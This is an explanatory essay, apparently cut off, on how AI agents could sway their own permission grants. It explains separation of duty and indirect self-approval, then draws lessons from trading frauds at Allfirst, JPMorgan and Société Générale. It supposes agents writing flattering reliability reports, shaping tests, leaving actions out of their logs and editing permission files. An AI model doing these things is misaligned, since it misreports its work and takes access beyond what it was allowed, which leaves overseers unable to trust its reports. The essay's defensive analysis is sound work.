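# Preventing AI agents from influencing their own permission grants

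## Separation of duty and the decision to grant a permission

Separation of duty is the rule that a sensitive task must require at least two parties. Banks and armed forces have long used it to guard against fraud and error. Engineers now apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look after its customer records. The agent can read the live production database but cannot change it, and it requests write access. The manager who has to decide has never watched the agent work, so they open a reliability summary that the agent wrote. The summary lists 412 tasks over three months and two minor errors, and the manager approves the request.

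The agent asked for the permission and a person decided whether to grant it. This broke no rule, and an auditor who checked only that two parties took part would find nothing wrong. But the person's involvement added something only if the summary would have looked worse had the agent been unreliable.

The manager's decision is a permission grant, which lets an agent or a person do something they could not do before, either once or permanently. The manager is the approver, though a program or another AI model can also fill that role. The evidence is whatever the approver consults, such as a report, metric, log or test result. Some of this vocabulary dates back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access and a principal as the entity that receives authorizations and is therefore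 the unit of accountability.

The same paper set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. In the example, least privilege is why the agent started with read access only. Separation of duty, which requires more than one party for a dangerous act, is why the agent could not grant itself more access.

### From two keys to a record of who did what

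Saltzer and Schroeder called their version of the rule "separation of privilege" and credited it to Roger Needham. He had observed in 1973 that a mechanism with two keys is sturdier than one with a single key, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is then enough to open it. Of these, deception needs the most attention, because two keys protect against a lie told to one keyholder only if the other does not rely on the same lie.

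David Clark and David Wilson set out the commercial form of the rule in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policies. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri repeat Clark and Wilson's main example, the purchase of goods, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (2007). The steps are to order the goods and record the order, check the invoice against the order, confirm that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and authorize the payment. A firm might let one employee do two of these steps, but it would not let the same employee place an order and authorize payment for it.

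Clark and Wilson proposed dividing an operation among several people so that the records would have to agree with what each person had seen. A computer can check that its records agree with each other, but it has no sensors to detect whether a crate of parts reached the warehouse. On this account, the second person matters because they observe something directly, as a warehouse clerk does by counting the boxes instead of reading the buyer's description of them. Later work on access control kept the requirement for several people but mostly did not specify what each of them should observe.

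Ravi Sandhu devised a way to enforce the rule separately for each transaction. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) proposes attaching to each record a short template of the steps that users may carry out on it. As users perform the steps, the template turns into a history. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives a fuller version and uses a cheque as an example. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it and a clerk issues the cheque, and all three must be different people. If Tom prepares a voucher and Dick approves it, the record holds both names, so the system blocks Tom from issuing the cheque and Harry has to do it. Tom can still issue cheques on vouchers that other clerks prepared.

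The history matters because a list of who currently holds which permission can mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with permission to authorize payments. Bob can now pay for his own order, even though he never held both permissions at once. A system that keeps no history has to resolve the open orders before it changes his permissions.

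Sandhu also considered the case where a program makes the approval decision. Sandhu argued that preparing, approving and issuing a cheque should remain three separate programs, and that no one programmer should be able to modify all of them. Some people at the time argued that separate steps then served no purpose, and that a single program could do all three so long as its programmer did not also run it in production. Sandhu's approach moves the separation from the people who perform the steps to the people who write the rules for performing them.

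### The k-user condition

Li and colleagues turned the rule into a condition that a computer can check. List the permissions p₁, …, pₙ that a sensitive task needs, and choose a number k, greater than 1 and no greater than n. The system is safe if no k − 1 users together hold every permission on the list. In symbols, for every choice of users u₁, …, uₖ₋₁,

perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}

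where perms(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds. It follows that no group of fewer than k users can complete the task.

In the opening example, granting the agent write access to the database might require three permissions: to file a request, to approve it, and to activate the new credential. With k = 2, the condition forbids any single party from holding all three, but it allows the agent to file the request and a manager to approve it and activate the credential. With k = 3, the condition also forbids any two parties from holding all three between them, so the company has to bring in a third party, such as a database administrator, to activate the credential.

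An agent can still approve its own requests even if no single party may hold all three permissions. Suppose the agent may file and approve, and the administrator may only activate. This satisfies the condition with k = 2 because the permissions are split between two parties. A second condition on the pair {file, approve}, also with k = 2, prevents the agent from holding both. Li and colleagues also combine two policies for the purchase of goods, where one requires three people for the four steps and another forbids any one person to hold both the order and the payment permission.

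Checking the condition is easy when k is small. For k = 2, a program only has to check each user in turn. In general the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Administrators therefore tend to rely on simpler rules about roles, such as a ban on belonging to both Accounting and Finance. Li and colleagues warn against confusing such a rule with the aim it serves. If someone later assigns every permission to a single role, the ban remains in force but protects nothing. A ban that applies only within one login session is weaker still, since a user can do half the task, log out, log in under the other role and finish it.

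Under the strictest version, the agent in the opening example holds only the permission to file, the manager only the permission to approve, and the administrator only the permission to activate. This arrangement meets every condition above, with k = 3, but the manager still decides from a summary that the agent wrote.

The condition counts the parties who act, but does not depend on who produced the information they act on. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the smallest groups of parties that can bring about an outcome. It acknowledges a related limit, since the method counts each reviewer as a separate party regardless of independence or diligence.

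(One could reply that the formalism has room for this. Add a permission to write the evidence, and require that nobody hold both that one and the permission to file. This is a good idea where it works. But evidence seldom comes from one place with one lock on it. An agent that can edit test files, choose which logs to quote or rename a category of errors can shape a summary without any permission called "write the summary". Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another, and here an innocent-looking permission to edit a file can carry a good part of the permission to approve.)

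### Indirect self-approval

Direct self-approval, in which the requester signs its own request, is easy to forbid. *L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs self-extending agents, lets an agent issue grants to the agents it creates but never to itself. In indirect self-approval, someone else formally issues the grant, but the requester controls the evidence, rules or reviewers that in effect determine it. A ban like the one in *L3M* does not prevent this, because the requester does not issue the grant.

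In the manager's case, the risk comes from the evidence. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, considers this risk greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also generates or selects the evidence for it. His example is a coding agent that writes a patch and then writes tests, which pass. The tests are evidence that the code works in the cases they cover, but they may show little about whether the original flaw is gone.

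Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a stronger statement about records. Suppose the claim is that every email an agent sent had a valid grant. In one possible history, the agent sends emails a and b, each with a grant. In another, it also sends c without a grant and leaves c out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second, a sound rule can never return it. The proof makes the generous assumption that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them. The same argument applies to the manager's summary, because a list of 412 successful tasks looks the same whether or not a 413th task wiped a table.

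Signatures do not fix this, because a signature covers only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues used a hash chain to protect the log that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. Each entry in the chain carries a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits show. The chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log outside that software flagged all 28. An agent's own log therefore cannot clear the agent, but it can still be used as evidence against it. If the log records an email that has no matching grant in a complete list of grants, that entry is enough to refute the claim.

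*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends that agents under observation not have sole control of the evidence system, and places logging and assessment under a separate branch of the organisation. This separation helps establish what happened, but as Zhao points out, neither a logged confirmation nor a formal grant shows what the approver understood.

An agent can also gain permissions without persuading anyone if it can edit the file that lists which of its actions need approval. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem in 1975. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a certain file, they wrote, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, then whether O'Hara can change the list of who may change that list, and so on. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an environment in which coding agents help scientists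 run computations, stops agents from making the first of these changes on their own. By default, its agents edit files in the user's project directories without asking. Writes anywhere else in the user's home directory always need the user's approval, because a change to the agent's own configuration could alter its permissions.

Finally, the requester may control the reviewer. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) traces the rule from accounting to modern catalogues of security controls, including the one published by the US standards agency NIST, where it is control AC-5. The paper also cites advice that companies divide sensitive work among several agents, so that one prepares a financial transaction and another validates it. It warns that this formal separation becomes self-approval where agents can approve one another. The two agents may also be instances (running copies)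 of the same model. They have different names in the log and count as two users under the k-user condition, but whether they judge requests independently is an empirical question.

Managers have always relied on reports from people who wanted something from them, and organisations did not collapse, which is a fair objection to the argument so far. Dykstra answers that delegation to people comes with safeguards that took centuries to build. A colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and punished, works slowly enough for meetings and audits to keep up, and will often admit to being unsure. Misleading that colleague takes social engineering (tricking a person), which security staff treat as an attack and counter with training, whereas planted text in a document may be enough to steer an agent. Institutions have had little time to build equivalent safeguards for software. Dykstra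 does not claim that delegation to people is safe, and lists insider threats and groupthink among the old problems. The difference is one of degree, but it affects how much weight an approver can put on a report from an agent that faces no consequences for misleading them.

### What a self-written report is worth

Some invented but plausible numbers show how much can depend on who writes a report. Suppose 1,000 agents request write access and 100 of them are unsafe. The approver reads a report on each agent and approves 95% of the safe ones, or 855 of 900.

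If the reports come from someone who tested the agents independently, perhaps only 10% of the unsafe agents pass. The approver then approves 10 unsafe agents along with the 855 safe ones, so about 1.2% of the approved agents are unsafe, compared with 10% of the agents before review.

If each agent writes its own report, the safe agents pass as often as before, but 80% of the unsafe ones also pass because they have learned what a good report looks like. The approver then admits 80 unsafe agents, and about 8.6% of the approved agents are unsafe. If the unsafe agents pass 95% of the time, as often as the safe ones, the approver learns nothing from the report and the unsafe share returns to 10%, the same as if the approver had chosen agents at random.

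| Unsafe agents that pass | Unsafe agents approved | All agents approved | Unsafe share of approved | Unsafe share of refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 80 | 935 | 8.6% | 30.8% |
| 95% | 95 | 950 | 10% | 10% |

Bayes' rule gives the unsafe share of approved agents as ub / (ub + (1 − u)a), where u is the unsafe share of the agents who ask, a is the rate at which safe agents pass, and b is the rate at which unsafe agents pass. For a given u, only the ratio of b to a matters. A long, detailed and well-written report is no evidence of safety if an unsafe agent could have produced it just as easily. If unsafe agents write better reports than safe ones, b exceeds a, and the review does harm because the unsafe share is higher among approved agents than among those who ask. At b = 99%, the unsafe share of approved agents is about 10.4%.

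The company would have trouble noticing this from its own statistics. As the reports lose their value, the approval rate climbs from 86.5% to 95%, which is also the rate the company would see if every agent were safe.

Adding a second approver helps much more when the two approvers have independent evidence. If both must agree, each runs separate tests and their mistakes are unrelated, the unsafe share falls to about 0.12%. If both instead read the agent's own report, and unsafe agents pass each of them 80% of the time, the share is still about 7.3%, even under the generous assumption that their mistakes are independent. If they react to the report in the same way, the share stays at 8.6%. All of these arrangements can satisfy the k-user condition with k = 3.

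## Traders who shaped their own risk limits at Allfirst and JPMorgan

Banks limit how much risk each trader may take. Such a limit is a permission grant that depends on a metric, because the trader may hold any position while the metric stays below a threshold, and nobody has to approve each trade. In symbols, the bank permits a position x as long as

R(x) ≤ L

where R is the bank's formula for risk and L is the limit. A trader who wants a larger position can ask a manager to raise L, which is an ordinary request for a permission. But the trader gains the same freedom if the formula changes so that it gives lower results, or if the position that goes into the formula is smaller than the one the trader really holds.

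At Allfirst, a bank in Baltimore, a currency trader entered false positions into the formula used to measure his risk and hid losses of about $691 million. At JPMorgan Chase, a unit built a new formula to measure the risk of its own positions. The new formula halved the unit's reported risk in the months before the unit lost more than $6 billion.

The metric in both cases was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio will exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. A bank can compute it by simulating many possible market moves, calculating the profit or loss under each, ranking the results, and taking one near the worst.

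Suppose a trader holds $100 million worth of yen, and the yen falls by 2% in the tenth-worst of 1,000 simulated days. The VaR is $2 million, above the trader's limit of $1.55 million. The trader records a sale of $50 million of yen that never took place. The bank's books now show a net holding of $50 million and a VaR of $1 million, which is within the limit, but the bank would still lose $2 million if the yen fell by 2%.

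### False positions at Allfirst

Allfirst's parent, Allied Irish Banks (AIB), discovered the losses in February 2002 and hired outside investigators. Their findings appeared the next month in Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002). AIB (2002) published it as the Ludwig report, after Eugene Ludwig, the former US Comptroller of the Currency who headed Promontory. The investigators called their conclusions preliminary. They had 30 days and no power to compel testimony, and the trader, John Rusnak, refused to speak to them.

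Rusnak joined Allfirst in 1993. He told his managers that he profited from small price differences between currency options and other currency contracts, but most of his real trades were bets on the direction of exchange rates. In about 1997 he bet heavily on the yen and lost. To hide the loss, he began recording options that did not exist. He usually entered two at a time, one sold and one bought, with equal premiums so that no cash had to move. The option he had supposedly sold expired the same day, and the other stayed on the books as a valuable asset.

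Rusnak's fictitious options also looked like hedges against his real positions, so they lowered his VaR. Allfirst calculated VaR with a model from AIB that took the tenth-worst of 1,000 simulated outcomes, and the investigators did not blame the losses on that method. Rusnak's share of the bank's VaR limit for currency trading was $1.55 million. He consistently exceeded it by wide margins, but the bank's systems rarely showed him over the limit.

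Rusnak also used a cruder method, inventing "holdover" trades, which are trades made after a certain hour that enter the bank's system the next day. An employee in the risk-control group was supposed to check the VaR independently, but her spreadsheet took some of its figures, including these trades, from Rusnak's own computer. AIB's staff later sampled 58 days in a three-month period and found holdover positions on 52 of them. Sometimes he left the same one in place for three days running. Anyone who checked the next day's records would have seen that the trades were missing, but the investigators found that nobody did, even though internal audit and risk control both knew he often reported such trades.

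Rusnak also came to supply the daily exchange rates that the bank used to value his positions. Allfirst's policy required its operations staff to value positions each month at prices from a source independent of the traders. A federal regulator raised the issue in 1995, internal auditors raised it again in 1998, and in 2000 the auditors confirmed that the monthly rates were independent. That year, a risk-control analyst proposed replacing a manual check of the daily rates with an automatic feed from Reuters, the market data service. Rusnak said he needed the rates to stay within his VaR limit and suggested taking them from one of his files. The analyst agreed, so the rates went from Reuters to Rusnak's hard disk before reaching anyone else.

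A colleague in risk assessment learned of this in July 2000 and wrote in her notes, "This is a failed procedure". When she asked why the operations staff could not get the rates themselves, the analyst replied that Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a second data feed. In early 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak for the spreadsheet and saw at once that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, did not come straight from Reuters. The bank did not fix the feed until October 2001.

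Even then nobody checked whether Rusnak had used the opening. The auditors took comfort from the fact that his prices matched independent ones at the time of the fix. AIB's own traders later established that he had manipulated prices and had apparently stopped in April 2001, around the time he had to hand over the spreadsheet. (These false prices served a different limit from the VaR. They distorted his reported profits and losses, so that he appeared to stay within his stop-loss, a cap of $200,000 on what he could lose in a month.)

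### Why the back office did not catch him

On paper, Allfirst divided trading duties among three offices, each under its own senior vice president. The front office made the trades, the middle office measured the risk, and the back office confirmed and settled the trades. To confirm a trade, the back office asks the bank on the other side whether the trade exists, which in principle exposes any lie the trader tells about it.

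The back office did not call to confirm the trades. Rusnak apparently persuaded one employee that pairs of options with no net payment needed no confirmation. The supposed counterparties were branches in Tokyo and Singapore, so calling them would have meant working in the middle of the night. The employee told the investigators that a meeting in early 2000 had approved skipping these confirmations, but the investigators could not verify this, and the practice had begun well before then.

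The separation was also weak higher up, because all three offices reported to the same treasurer, who was responsible for both trading profits and the controls on trading. He relied on the head of the front office, who knew little about currencies, defended Rusnak reflexively, and tried to have all questions about Rusnak's trades sent to himself. According to documents from the time, Rusnak threatened to have back-office staff fired. The staff believed that management sided with traders because traders made the money.

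That belief was also based on Rusnak's figures. His bonus was 30% of his net trading profits above five times his salary. For 2001 he was due $220,456 on a salary of $112,000, which implies reported profits of roughly $1.3 million in a year when his hidden losses grew by $373 million.

Auditors who worked outside the treasury did little better. In August 2000 they sampled 25 transactions to see whether the back office had confirmed them. Only one was a currency option, and it was real. About half of the 63 currency options then on the books were fictitious, so checking two options would have caught a fictitious one about three times in four, and checking five would have caught one more than 95% of the time. The auditors were independent of Rusnak, but most of the trades they chose were of a kind unlikely to go unconfirmed.

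In May 2001 a market source told AIB that Allfirst was trading currencies very heavily, and AIB's chief executive telephoned Allfirst's treasurer directly to ask about it. The treasurer replied in a memo that there had been no unusual transactions and that daily turnover averaged $159 million. AIB accepted this account of his own department. In the weeks after the memo, daily turnover was at least three or four times the average he had reported, and on some days it approached $4 billion. The investigators had no evidence that the treasurer knew of the fraud.

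US banks are expected to keep traders away from their desks for two weeks a year, so that someone else must take over their work and may notice problems. Allfirst let Rusnak keep trading from his computer during his holidays, which removed most of the benefit.

### How the loss came to light

In December 2001 a back-office supervisor noticed two option tickets without confirmations on an employee's desk. He pointed out that the trades did not in fact offset, since they expired on different dates, and by his account he told the employee to confirm every such trade in future. The treasurer had meanwhile ordered Rusnak to use less of the bank's money. In January the treasurer saw that this use had risen again and that currency turnover in December had reached $25 billion, and decided to close Rusnak's positions.

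On 30 January 2002 the supervisor checked again and found 12 unconfirmed trades. The employee telephoned the Asian banks that night. The banks replied that they had no such options on their books or did not trade them. Rusnak then produced 12 written confirmations, which he had made on his computer and stored in a file labelled "fake docs". The back office thought the confirmations looked false and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone. Rusnak's manager warned that if the questions drove Rusnak to quit, the back office would lose jobs. On Monday 4 February Rusnak did not come to work.

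The investigators found that most of the loss's later growth came from genuine options that Rusnak sold for cash in 2001 and then removed from the books by recording false repurchases.

| Date | Assets that did not exist ($m) | Debts missing from the books ($m) | Cumulative loss ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | 89.8 | 0 | 89.8 |
| End of 2000 | 300.8 | 0 | 300.8 |
| End of 2001 | 293.2 | 380.8 | 674.0 |
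| 8 February 2002 | 291.6 | 397.3 | 691.2 |

The last row includes another $2.3 million that Rusnak lost on legitimate trades in 2002. The telephone calls that eventually exposed him would have worked just as well at the end of 1999, when the loss was 13% of its final size, and they required neither a better risk model nor a more skilled auditor.

### The new risk model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its holdings, the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, consisted of derivatives whose value depended on how likely investors thought companies were to default. In December 2011 the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer told the office to shrink this portfolio over the coming year, as Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick recount in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale A* (2014). The office's traders made it much larger instead. Their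 positions became so big that rivals nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale.

Two long inquiries followed. A task force of the bank's own management reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that March. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, doubted the task force's independence. He pointed to a passage in which it described its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with Dimon's own conclusions. The task force did fault Dimon for not testing what others told him about the office. Still, the bank was reporting on itself, so its account is most convincing where it is unfavorable to the bank, as it is on the risk model.

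In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office exceeded its own VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers raised the limits until the end of the month. The office was hurrying to finish a new VaR model, which its staff expected to lower the figure. The bank adopted the model at the end of January, and according to the Senate subcommittee the office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. In the terms used above, managers first raised L and then approved a new R, after which the breach disappeared even though the portfolio had not shrunk.

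The analyst who built the model worked for the traders and had never built a VaR model before. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investor site's digest of the Senate report, notes that this arrangement broke no bank policy. He then ran the model himself, uploading the key trading data by hand every day. The model was a series of Excel spreadsheets, and the consultancy Calleam quotes the task force's finding that someone had to complete them "by a process of copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another".

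A separate team that did not report to the traders, the Model Review Group, had to approve the model before the bank could use it. But the task force found that the reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results that the Chief Investment Office had submitted, and that they required only limited testing against past data. The reviewers were in much the same position as the manager who reads the agent's own summary, and AI laboratories face a similar problem when a model helps produce its own test results.

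Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an unsigned case study, points out that the reviewers judged whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that the unit proposing it was the one whose positions would look safer under it. When several methods are defensible, the proposer can pick the one that gives the lowest result.

### Spreadsheet errors and other limits

The model also contained mistakes. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the task force's finding that a formula error had lowered the VaR. The spreadsheet measured price movements by dividing the difference between the old and new values by their sum, when the analyst had meant to divide by their average. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every movement. For a price rise from 100 to 110, it gave about 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of about 9.5% (10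 divided by 105).

The task force concluded only that the formula error had probably made prices look half as volatile as they were and lowered the VaR. The error may not explain the whole drop from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways and its builders had expected the change of method to greatly reduce the VaR.

According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank found the errors in early May 2012 and went back to the previous model. It then raised the office's published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The bank had therefore supervised the portfolio for about three months with a figure roughly half what the older model would have given, while the traders added to their positions.

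The Chief Investment Office had limits on five risk measures, including VaR, and the Senate subcommittee found that the office breached all five limits. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches between January and April 2012. By mid-April, one measure, which estimated how much the portfolio would lose if the cost of insuring against default rose very slightly, was more than ten times its limit. The subcommittee found that traders and risk staff repeatedly attacked the accuracy of the measures and proposed changes that would lower the results. It also found that managers mostly let breaches pass, raised limits or changed how they calculated risk, and seldom made the traders reduce their positions.

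Some of the bank's measures were poor, and risk staff should question the metrics they use. A limit set for a small portfolio, for example, may make little sense for a large one. But five measures of different kinds had all indicated too much risk. If faults in the measures had caused the breaches, one would expect some faults to overstate the risk and others to understate it.

### Error, pressure and deceit

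The two cases differ most in intent. At Allfirst, Rusnak invented trades, forged documents and corrupted a price feed. Others were careless, inexperienced or too deferential, but the investigators had no evidence that anyone else in the treasury knew of the fraud before the events that exposed it.

The JPMorgan investigations treated the spreadsheet formula as an error, and neither established that the analyst had introduced it on purpose. But the analyst described himself as rushed, and the task force saw some evidence that the limit breach had led reviewers to work faster and become more willing to overlook flaws. A desk will complain within days about an error that makes it look riskier than it is, but nobody there has a reason to look for an error in its favour. This one survived until large losses prompted a review. The errors that remain will therefore tend to favour the desk, even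 if no one cheats.

The evidence of deceit at JPMorgan concerns how traders valued the portfolio. The Senate subcommittee found that they had stopped pricing their positions near the middle of the range of market quotes and had chosen more favourable prices that hid losses. In July 2012 the bank restated its first-quarter results, reducing its net income by $459 million. US prosecutors charged two former employees in 2013 over the valuations and dropped the charges in 2017.

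JPMorgan Chase also accepted consent orders from two US banking regulators on 14 January 2013. It reported that many of the actions the orders required matched recommendations from its own task force and a committee of its board.

### The economics of influence activities

Economists had described the general problem well before either case. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, considered employees who cannot easily change jobs and whose contracts do not compensate them for managers' later decisions. Such employees will spend valuable time trying to influence managers who have discretion over decisions that affect them. He concluded that an efficient organisation limits managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a great deal to the people affected but little to the organisation as a whole.

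Milgrom and John Roberts extended the argument in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). They divided the costs of influence into three kinds. First, staff waste effort, for instance by polishing their credentials instead of working. Second, managers make worse decisions because staff have distorted or withheld information. Third, the organisation's defences against influence also do harm, since a rule that stops managers from listening to special pleading also stops them from hearing good reasons. These costs arise even when the people in charge are honest and intelligent.

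Milgrom and Roberts argued that managers cannot solve this problem by promising to ignore anyone who tries to influence them, because the promise would not be credible. If a firm announces that it will promote whoever produces the most, it will still want to promote someone else if that person is better qualified for the new post. The staff foresee this and work on their qualifications. Managers also depend on others for information, and the people who know most about a decision are often those it affects. The US Congress, for example, has to rely on the military for information about military spending.

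(Could managers correct for the bias, as one discounts a salesman's praise of his own car? Milgrom and Roberts allowed that this sometimes works. It requires the manager to know which way the informant leans and to work out what the informant really knows, and they thought this impossible where motives are mixed and the subject is complicated.)

The trade-off is simple to write down. Let G be the gain from good decisions that a manager can make only with discretion, D the damage from bad decisions that influence brings about, and T the cost of the time that staff spend on influence and managers spend on resisting it. Compared with a fixed rule, discretion is worth keeping if

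G > D + T

In a hypothetical case, a trading desk asks for a temporary increase in its limit 20 times a year. Fifteen requests are justified, and approving each one earns the bank $100,000. The other five are unjustified, and approving each one costs it $200,000 on average. A risk officer who relies on the desk's own account approves all the justified requests and four of the unjustified ones, and the arguments take up $600,000 of staff time. The bank gains $1.5 million and loses $1.4 million, which leaves it $100,000 better off than if it had forbidden all increases. If the officer has independent evidence, still approves all the justified requests but only one unjustified one, and spends $400,000 on time and checks, the bank ends up $900,000 better off.

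| Arrangement | Net gain if a bad increase costs $200,000 | Net gain if a bad increase costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Officer decides from the desk's account | $0.1m | −$3.1m |
| No increases allowed | $0 | $0 |
| Officer decides from independent evidence | $0.9m | $0.1m |

In the last column, mistakes cause five times the losses. Discretion based on the desk's own account is now far worse than a flat ban, and even independent evidence brings only a slight net benefit.

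Milgrom would limit discretion over decisions like the timing of JPMorgan's new risk model. Whether the model took effect in January or April mattered greatly to a desk that was over its limit in January, but it should have mattered little to the bank as a whole. A bank could forbid changes to a unit's risk measure while that unit is over its limit, or it could run the old and new models side by side for a while and apply the higher figure. Either rule would sometimes delay a better model, and the desk would lose some profitable trades. JPMorgan would have lost nothing from the delay, since it abandoned the new model in May.

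The size of the limit is a less clear case, because it matters greatly to both the desk and the bank. If nobody could ever raise the limit, traders would have to sell in a disorderly market, and the bank might lose more than if they waited. For decisions like this, the numerical case supports improving the evidence rather than reducing discretion.

Allfirst fits less well, because Rusnak didn't need to persuade anyone to raise his VaR limit. His reported figure stayed below it. An automatic rule that stopped his trading at $1.55 million, with no manager able to override it, would have used the same spreadsheet and let him continue. Limiting managers' discretion keeps traders from talking them into a different decision, but it doesn't prevent false inputs. It may even increase the incentive to supply them, since a fixed rule depends only on the reported figure.

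Milgrom and Roberts also discuss limiting contact between decision-makers and the people they judge, but this defence might well have made matters worse. Keeping a requester's arguments from an approver helps only if the approver has better information to rely on. The committee that oversaw Allfirst's market risks received only one statistic specific to currency trading, the VaR limits. The Ludwig team thought the committee should have asked the head trader to explain his strategy in person, and recommended that such committees regularly invite risk-takers to do so. Rusnak's manager, who wanted to field the questions himself, tried harder than anyone else at Allfirst to restrict communication.

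Influence did play a part in the back office, where a junior employee had discretion over whether to confirm a pair of Asian options. This small decision mattered a great deal to Rusnak. Milgrom's remedy applies almost exactly here. The investigators recommended that the bank confirm every trade immediately, whether or not cash moved, which would remove the employee's discretion. They also recommended that risk control check all market prices directly with a market source, that a group independent of the traders prepare the daily profit figures, and that the back and middle offices report to the chief executive through someone outside the trading business.

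These controls cost money, and for a small operation they may cost more than the trading earns. Allfirst budgeted only $1 million to $2 million a year in revenue from all its currency trading. The investigators concluded that a desk that size could not pay for the staff and systems needed to control it, and advised AIB to consider closing it. Similarly, if independently checking a permission would cost more than the permission is worth, refusing it is cheaper.

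## Insider abuse of privilege at Société Générale, the NSA and Ubiquiti

Unlike Rusnak and the JPMorgan traders, who needed room under a limit that someone else had set, some insiders already have enough access to take what they want, and the same access lets them alter the records that would expose them. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, could enter and delete trades in the system that measured his risk. Edward Snowden ran computers for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and his account gave him access to far more than his work required. Nickolas Sharp, a developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, could change how long the company kept its logs.

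### Kerviel and the timetable of checks

Kerviel had worked in the bank's middle office, which records and checks trades, before he became a trader. His job was to sell turbo warrants, a type of option that lapses if a share or index passes a set price, and to hedge them so that the bank ran little risk. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, describes how he instead bet on European share indices from early 2007. These bets reached €30 billion that October and earned €1.5 billion over the year. He closed them by the end of December, then built a new position of €49 billion between 2 and 18 January 2008. The bank discovered it on 20 January, sold it over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the previous year's hidden gains.

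The market risk limit for Kerviel's whole desk was €125 million. Like Rusnak, he kept his reported risk low by recording trades that did not exist. The inspectors found 947 that offset his real positions, another 115 that hid profits, and at least nine false accounting adjustments. He had to hide the profits because such large gains would have revealed the bets behind them. His manager compared the desk's net position with the limit, and the inspectors thought he did this part of his job satisfactorily, but the fictitious trades had already reduced the figure he was checking.

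A fictitious trade can be discovered when somebody tries to confirm or settle it, and Kerviel knew when that would happen. He favoured trades that the bank would not confirm until shortly before a distant settlement date, then cancelled them and entered new ones. He made the accounting adjustments within a month because staff checked them only at month end. He also varied his methods, so he dealt with the same control staff less often.

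In January 2007 Kerviel's direct manager resigned, and the bank left the post empty for two and a half months. The desk's most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results, but in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main portfolio. By the end of that month his concealed position had reached about €5.5 billion.

### The 74 alerts

The inspectors counted as an alert any email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 between June 2006 and January 2008, of which 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 an indirect link and 10 no established link. (A press account of the bank's investigation, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, gave the number as 93.)

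| Check that produced the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 |
| Monthly comparison of trading results with the accounts | 13 |
| Comparison of trading and settlement systems | 10 |
| Changes in accounting balances | 7 |
| Entry of trades | 6 |
| Reconciliation between companies in the group | 5 |
| Six other checks | 8 |

The alerts were spread over many teams, but even a single team could see the amounts growing. In January 2007 the accountants who reconciled the bank's books with those of a subsidiary found a discrepancy of €7 million on Kerviel's main portfolio. They found €7 million again in April, €242 million in May and two discrepancies totalling €1.6 billion in June. They asked the operations division about them, as the procedure required, but did not tell their superiors. They accepted the answer that someone had entered the wrong counterparty.

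The inspectors concluded that control staff had rarely broken the rules. Under the procedures, they had to resolve discrepancies, and Kerviel made this easy by cancelling or correcting the trade that caused each one. France's banking regulator fined the bank €4 million in a decision published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008). The regulator found that control staff had prioritized clearing anomalies and had no tool to show that many of them came from one trader. An alert closed when the figures matched again, even if no one had established why they had differed.

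Kerviel's explanations sometimes reached the controllers through his trading assistant, who was supposed to provide a first check on his activity and reported to the operations division, which was independent of the traders. When the middle office asked the assistant about a discrepancy in July 2007, he asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged. The inspectors also found that the assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. They saw signs of collusion but could not question him and left the matter to the courts, and only Kerviel later stood trial. The Commission bancaire found that such assistants lacked the necessary independence from traders in practice, even though the organisation chart showed them as independent. That finding holds whether or not Kerviel's assistant was guilty.

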